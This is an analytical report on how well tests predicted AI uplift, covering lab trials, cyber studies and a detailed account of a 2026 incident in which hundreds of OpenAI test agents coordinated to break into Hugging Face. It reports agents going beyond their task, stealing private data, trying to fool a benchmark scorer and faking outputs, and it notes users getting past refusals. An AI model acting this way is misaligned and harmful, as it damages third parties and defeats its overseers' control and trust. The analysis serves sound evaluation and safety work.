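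Many people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weaker defence than it seems, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in a few weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few participants managed all three core tasks, so success with one basic skill was a poor predictor of success with all three.

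A later look at the participants' notebooks also casts doubt on the tacit-knowledge explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which can be done entirely on a computer, and then assemble them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work.

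But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Among those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice about this choice, so a component that should have suited an AI was failing before anyone's manual skill was tested. A specialist would probably have caught many of these errors. The attempts failed because the AI made a mistake and the person couldn't recognise it, so it would be misleading to call either one the weak part. Some of the 31 people with the wrong pieces or method might have failed at the practical stage even if they had chosen correctly, so 41% may be too high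 for the whole group.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible. But better advice on one step doesn't show how many novices would finish the sequence, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test that uses raw experimental data from 100 routine tasks. This is closer to laboratory work than earlier tests based on tidy figures from scientific papers, but it measures interpretation rather than practical skill.

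It seems safe to conclude from the trial that written scores greatly overstated how much the models of mid-2025 would help a typical novice in a laboratory, and that a fivefold increase in the success rate on a typical task was very unlikely. The trial doesn't show how much those models would have helped a trained biologist, who would ask better questions and reject more of the bad answers. It also doesn't set an upper limit on how much they could help determined novices with more time, since, as Righetti points out, trials like this measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it.

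Greater uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller proportion. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They may have allowed for the parts of the pathway that the trial left out.

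### Chatbots with people, then agents almost alone

Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, gave the same computer security challenges to people and to AI agents. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, conducted for the AI Security Institute. Half of the participants could use AI models released by August 2025 as chatbots. The challenges formed three attack chains, which the researchers describe as end to end.

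In most comparisons, AI did not produce a statistically significant increase in chain completion. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds, but the researchers call this limited evidence.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices basic skills or the motivation to continue, but did less to help them carry out later steps. Similarly, in the biology trial, AI helped people start tasks and get further through them, but did not clearly help more people finish.

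The models' safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages to get an answer. The biology trial had removed some of these obstacles, so the two trials tested slightly different things, though neither found a clear effect on whether people finished. A skilled attacker might lose less time to refusals than the RAND participants did.

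In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, taking under an hour on each. The human participants had had eight hours. Computing for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

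Anyone who used the first study to predict what a novice could achieve in mid-2026 would have been badly wrong. By then, the agent interpreted each answer, entered the commands and worked out what to ask next, all of which the novice previously had to do. The novice only had to install the software, state a goal and restart stalled programs.

However, the later study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. A trial that gave people the April 2026 models as chatbots would show how much of the difference in results came from better models, and running the August 2025 models as agents would show how much came from removing the person. Without either test, the studies don't prove that people had been holding the older models back.

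As on AISI's ranges, nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left on a system, which saved time and money. Nobody had arranged the handover, so an operation with several models may not always need a person to connect their work.

### When expertise helps more than it did in the trials

Novices gained more than technical participants on RAND's easiest chain, but more skilled teams gained more in a security competition in November 2025. The competition had 36 challenges, and 120 teams used AI agents while 958 didn't. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, which analyses the company's own data, reports that AI made elite teams 4.1 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that less-skilled teams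 had weaker outcomes.

The company sells security training, so it benefits from the message that human skill still matters. More importantly, teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been different to begin with. Still, the result fits the formula at the start of this section, because an expert who can check and direct an agent should get more from it than someone who can't. RAND's result may differ because its easiest chain left technical participants little room to improve.

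A developer therefore learns little from a trial with students about how much a model could help a capable criminal group. Righetti calls for trials with teams of experts, but such teams are hard to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### Specialists and money without integration

Even groups of experts often fail to combine their work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that biological weapons programmes, however much they spent, rarely achieved what their sponsors expected. Particular people and teams held the necessary knowledge, and a programme made progress only if it could pass that knowledge on.

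Secrecy makes integration difficult. A covert programme keeps its teams apart so that no one person can reveal too much, but this also prevents one team from learning why another's work failed. Each team might be competent at its own part while the programme makes little progress. The Soviet Union eventually produced biological weapons, but it needed decades and tens of thousands of staff.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members and a great deal of money. It tried for several years in the early 1990s to make biological weapons, but its attempts to use them are not known to have made anyone ill. Its chemical programme was more successful. The sect's nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands, although it had hoped to kill many more.

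Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the sect's rigid hierarchy made these programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed them and judged their progress. The same leaders and organisation failed with one kind of weapon but killed people with another, so a group's failure at one way of causing harm is weak evidence that it would fail at the next.

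AI could weaken some of these barriers. If ten specialists may all need to share knowledge with one another, they form 45 pairs. A group of three that used AI in place of seven specialists would have only three pairs to coordinate, and fewer people who might reveal the project. But those three people would have to notice when the AI was wrong about subjects none of them had studied, which many of the novices in the laboratory trial failed to do.

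## Whether test results matched what agents did to real systems

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. No person planned the attack or linked its steps. OpenAI had launched the agents to take a component test, so the attack can be compared with what people had expected based on such tests.

### A component test that became an intrusion

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a known flaw in a program and has to turn it into a working exploit. This is roughly step 3 of the six-step intrusion. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string.

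Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and 93% of the tasks they later discussed with one another were among the 198.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

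Together they completed every step of the intrusion:

| Step | What the agents did | When (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey | Searched for material about their test and found working user credentials exposed online | 8–10 July |
| 2. Find a flaw | Got a server to disclose files it should have kept private | Early on 11 July |
| 3. Control one machine | Ran their own commands on a production server | About 16:00 on 11 July |
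| 4. Gain wider permissions | Took full control of the underlying machine | Late on 11 July |
| 5. Move through the network | Gained administrator-level access to connected groups of machines | Around midnight and early on 12 July |
| 6. Copy data out | Took private datasets and four private code repositories | 11–13 July |

According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on one server to administrative access across several groups of machines.

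The agents took the steps out of order. They began downloading private datasets at about 06:00 on 11 July, ten hours before any of them ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. The flaw from step 2 was enough to get that data without steps 3 to 5. A test showing that the agents couldn't take control of a server would therefore not have shown that they couldn't steal data.

The agents had also failed the component task that OpenAI gave them. An agent that can't exploit one particular flaw during a test may still be able to break into a company with different flaws.

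### How the agents shared the work

One agent found the exposed credentials and posted them for the others. The next day it discovered how to make the server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and published it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to use it. A third agent, the first to run commands on a server, then became one of the coordinators that assigned agents to different "lanes" of the attack.

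The agents also handed over work better than those in the replication experiments, which had often failed to brief their successors. The agent that started the message board passed a file of notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed several research projects and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

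The agents sometimes failed to coordinate. They overwrote each other's files, and one accidentally impersonated another. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. This was their most consequential mistake, and nobody corrected it. They spent days trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have submitted the string.

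Component tests and cyber ranges usually run one agent at a time, so they miss the effect of sharing discoveries. That effect can be very large. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent gets one try at each step with a 1% chance of success:

| Who attempts the attack | Chance that someone completes it |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 700 agents working separately | 0.07% |
| 700 agents that share every success | 99.7% |

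In the last case, all 700 agents can start the second step as soon as one of them completes the first. In terms of the milestone calculations by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a message board lets the group keep its progress when an individual agent fails.

The 99.7% figure assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, which is unrealistic for copies of the same model. Such copies will often fail for the same reason, as they did when hundreds of them accepted the same mistaken idea about the scorer.

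It is also unclear how much the break-in depended on having many agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But their examples come mostly from the attempts to fool the scorer. Some of those experiments needed agents to volunteer, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and could not see what happened next. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises in the break-in to one instance of the research model, whereas the independent report credits different agents with the main breakthroughs. If OpenAI is right, a single agent might have been able to carry out much of the attack, given the credentials and ideas that others had posted.

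### Where the attack stopped

Hugging Face's systems blocked some of the agents' requests. One GPT-5.6 agent got control of a server but could not read the wider network's secrets. Agents also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected with security tests, according to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

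Defenders were only part of the reason the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody can tell how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

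### What the tests had suggested

The published assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated 9 July, two days before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concluded that the model could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits but could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The card included these results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
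|---|---|
| Irregular's single tasks | Solved all 22 at least once |
| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | Solved 7 of 11, with an average success rate of 28% |
| The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range | Completed 7 of 10 attacks |
| OpenAI's tests on widely used, well-protected software | Produced no complete working exploit |

The range result was the best guide to what happened. A model that can usually take over an undefended network might well take over parts of a real one once it gets in. Irregular's scenarios also gave some warning, depending on which score a reader used. The model succeeded in 28% of attempts on average, but it solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. The second score is more relevant when hundreds of agents are trying and only one has to succeed.

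OpenAI's tests understated the risk of this attack. Their targets included web browsers, whose developers put great effort into security. At Hugging Face, the agents needed only credentials that users had left exposed and a weakness in the system that processed uploaded datasets. The test was harder than the real step, so a model's failure on it was poor evidence that the model couldn't break in.

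Even so, the attack doesn't clearly refute OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part than the research model. The Sol agent that took control of a server reproduced a method another agent had already found. That resembles a run with a hint, and is weak evidence of whether Sol would have found the method itself. When OpenAI released an updated version of Sol in August, it still rated the model High for cybersecurity, below the Critical level.

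There is no comparable published assessment of the research model, the second model involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI described it as "even more capable" than Sol. In August, OpenAI called it comparable in scale to Sol. The two descriptions are compatible, because training can make one model more capable than another of the same size, and OpenAI had trained this one for persistence and for working with other agents. But if it was much more capable than Sol, Sol's scores can't be treated as a prediction of what it would do.

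The word "hardened" also makes the prediction difficult to check, because it doesn't specify which defences a target has. In its technical report, OpenAI says the incident showed that agents can attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face had active defenders, who detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with AI, but its servers could be made to run commands hidden in an uploaded dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, so a simulated network can be a harder target than a real company.

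### Warnings from the agents' own behaviour

The clearest warnings came from what OpenAI's agents had already done outside their assigned tasks. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system. Security staff traced unusual activity to the test on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other signs.

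Capability scores couldn't have given this warning, because they measure what a model can do when asked. Nobody asked these agents to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that doing so was outside their task. The system card did report that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

Low rates can be misleading when agents influence each other. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share reached the message board. But of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. A test of isolated agents would not have shown how readily they join an attack already under way, because it would have measured only how rarely an agent starts one alone.

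OpenAI's usual safeguards might have made the attack less likely. The company had switched off its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. The attack is therefore better evidence of what the models could do than of how often the released versions would do it.

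### How much one attack can prove

A successful attack can disprove a claim that a model is incapable of it, but can't show how often the model would succeed. The 700 agents count statistically as one event because they shared information and attacked the same company. How much risk this event suggests depends on how many similar experiments OpenAI ran without such an attack. The risk would be high if there were ten and much lower if there were thousands.

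People are also more likely to hear about attacks that succeed. A failed attempt may look like background noise to the target, and the developer may never read the transcript. The AI Security Institute's incident report is more useful here because it gives both the total number of runs and the number in which agents acted against real targets.

In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches show that OpenAI's models were not the only ones able to get into real systems by mid-2026. The report gives only the successes, so to compare them with range results, an evaluator would also need to know how each organisation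 was defended and how many other targets the models had tried and failed to breach.

Developers supply most of the evidence about their own incidents, and they have an interest in how the public interprets it. OpenAI chose the dates that the independent investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators checked these against the message board and estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

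The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because there was far too much material for three people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had faked, although the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

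The victim's records provide an independent check. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as having reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, the same day that the investigators found a surge in messages. The main events are therefore well supported, but the agents' reasons and the exact division of work are less certain.

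### What would make an incident a proper test

After the attack, METR proposed questions for future investigations. As The Decoder summarises them, they cover which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The answers would help a developer to prevent another incident. To check a prediction made from component tests, a report would also need to include:

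- the exact model's component scores from before the incident, with the same tools and a similar budget;
- the number of agents that had the same opportunity, including those that did nothing harmful;
- the number of attempts and successes at each step;
- what each agent had when it began a step, and whether it had found this itself or received it from another agent or a person;
- the target's defences, and when its defenders noticed and responded;
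- why each run ended.

An evaluator could then compare the expected success rate at each step with the actual rate. Suppose component tests gave a model a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw, but only two of 100 agents found one at the company. The tests would have overestimated the model at that step. If 60 of the other 98 agents then used the posted flaw to take control of a server, the evaluator would also know that these agents could complete the later step and had reached it because the flaw was shared.

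The public reports on Hugging Face contain parts of this record, such as the order of events and many of the exchanges between agents. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched and details of their budgets, citing intellectual property. It has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so outsiders can't run the missing component tests. Unless OpenAI publishes component scores from before the attack, nobody else can check whether those scores would have predicted it.
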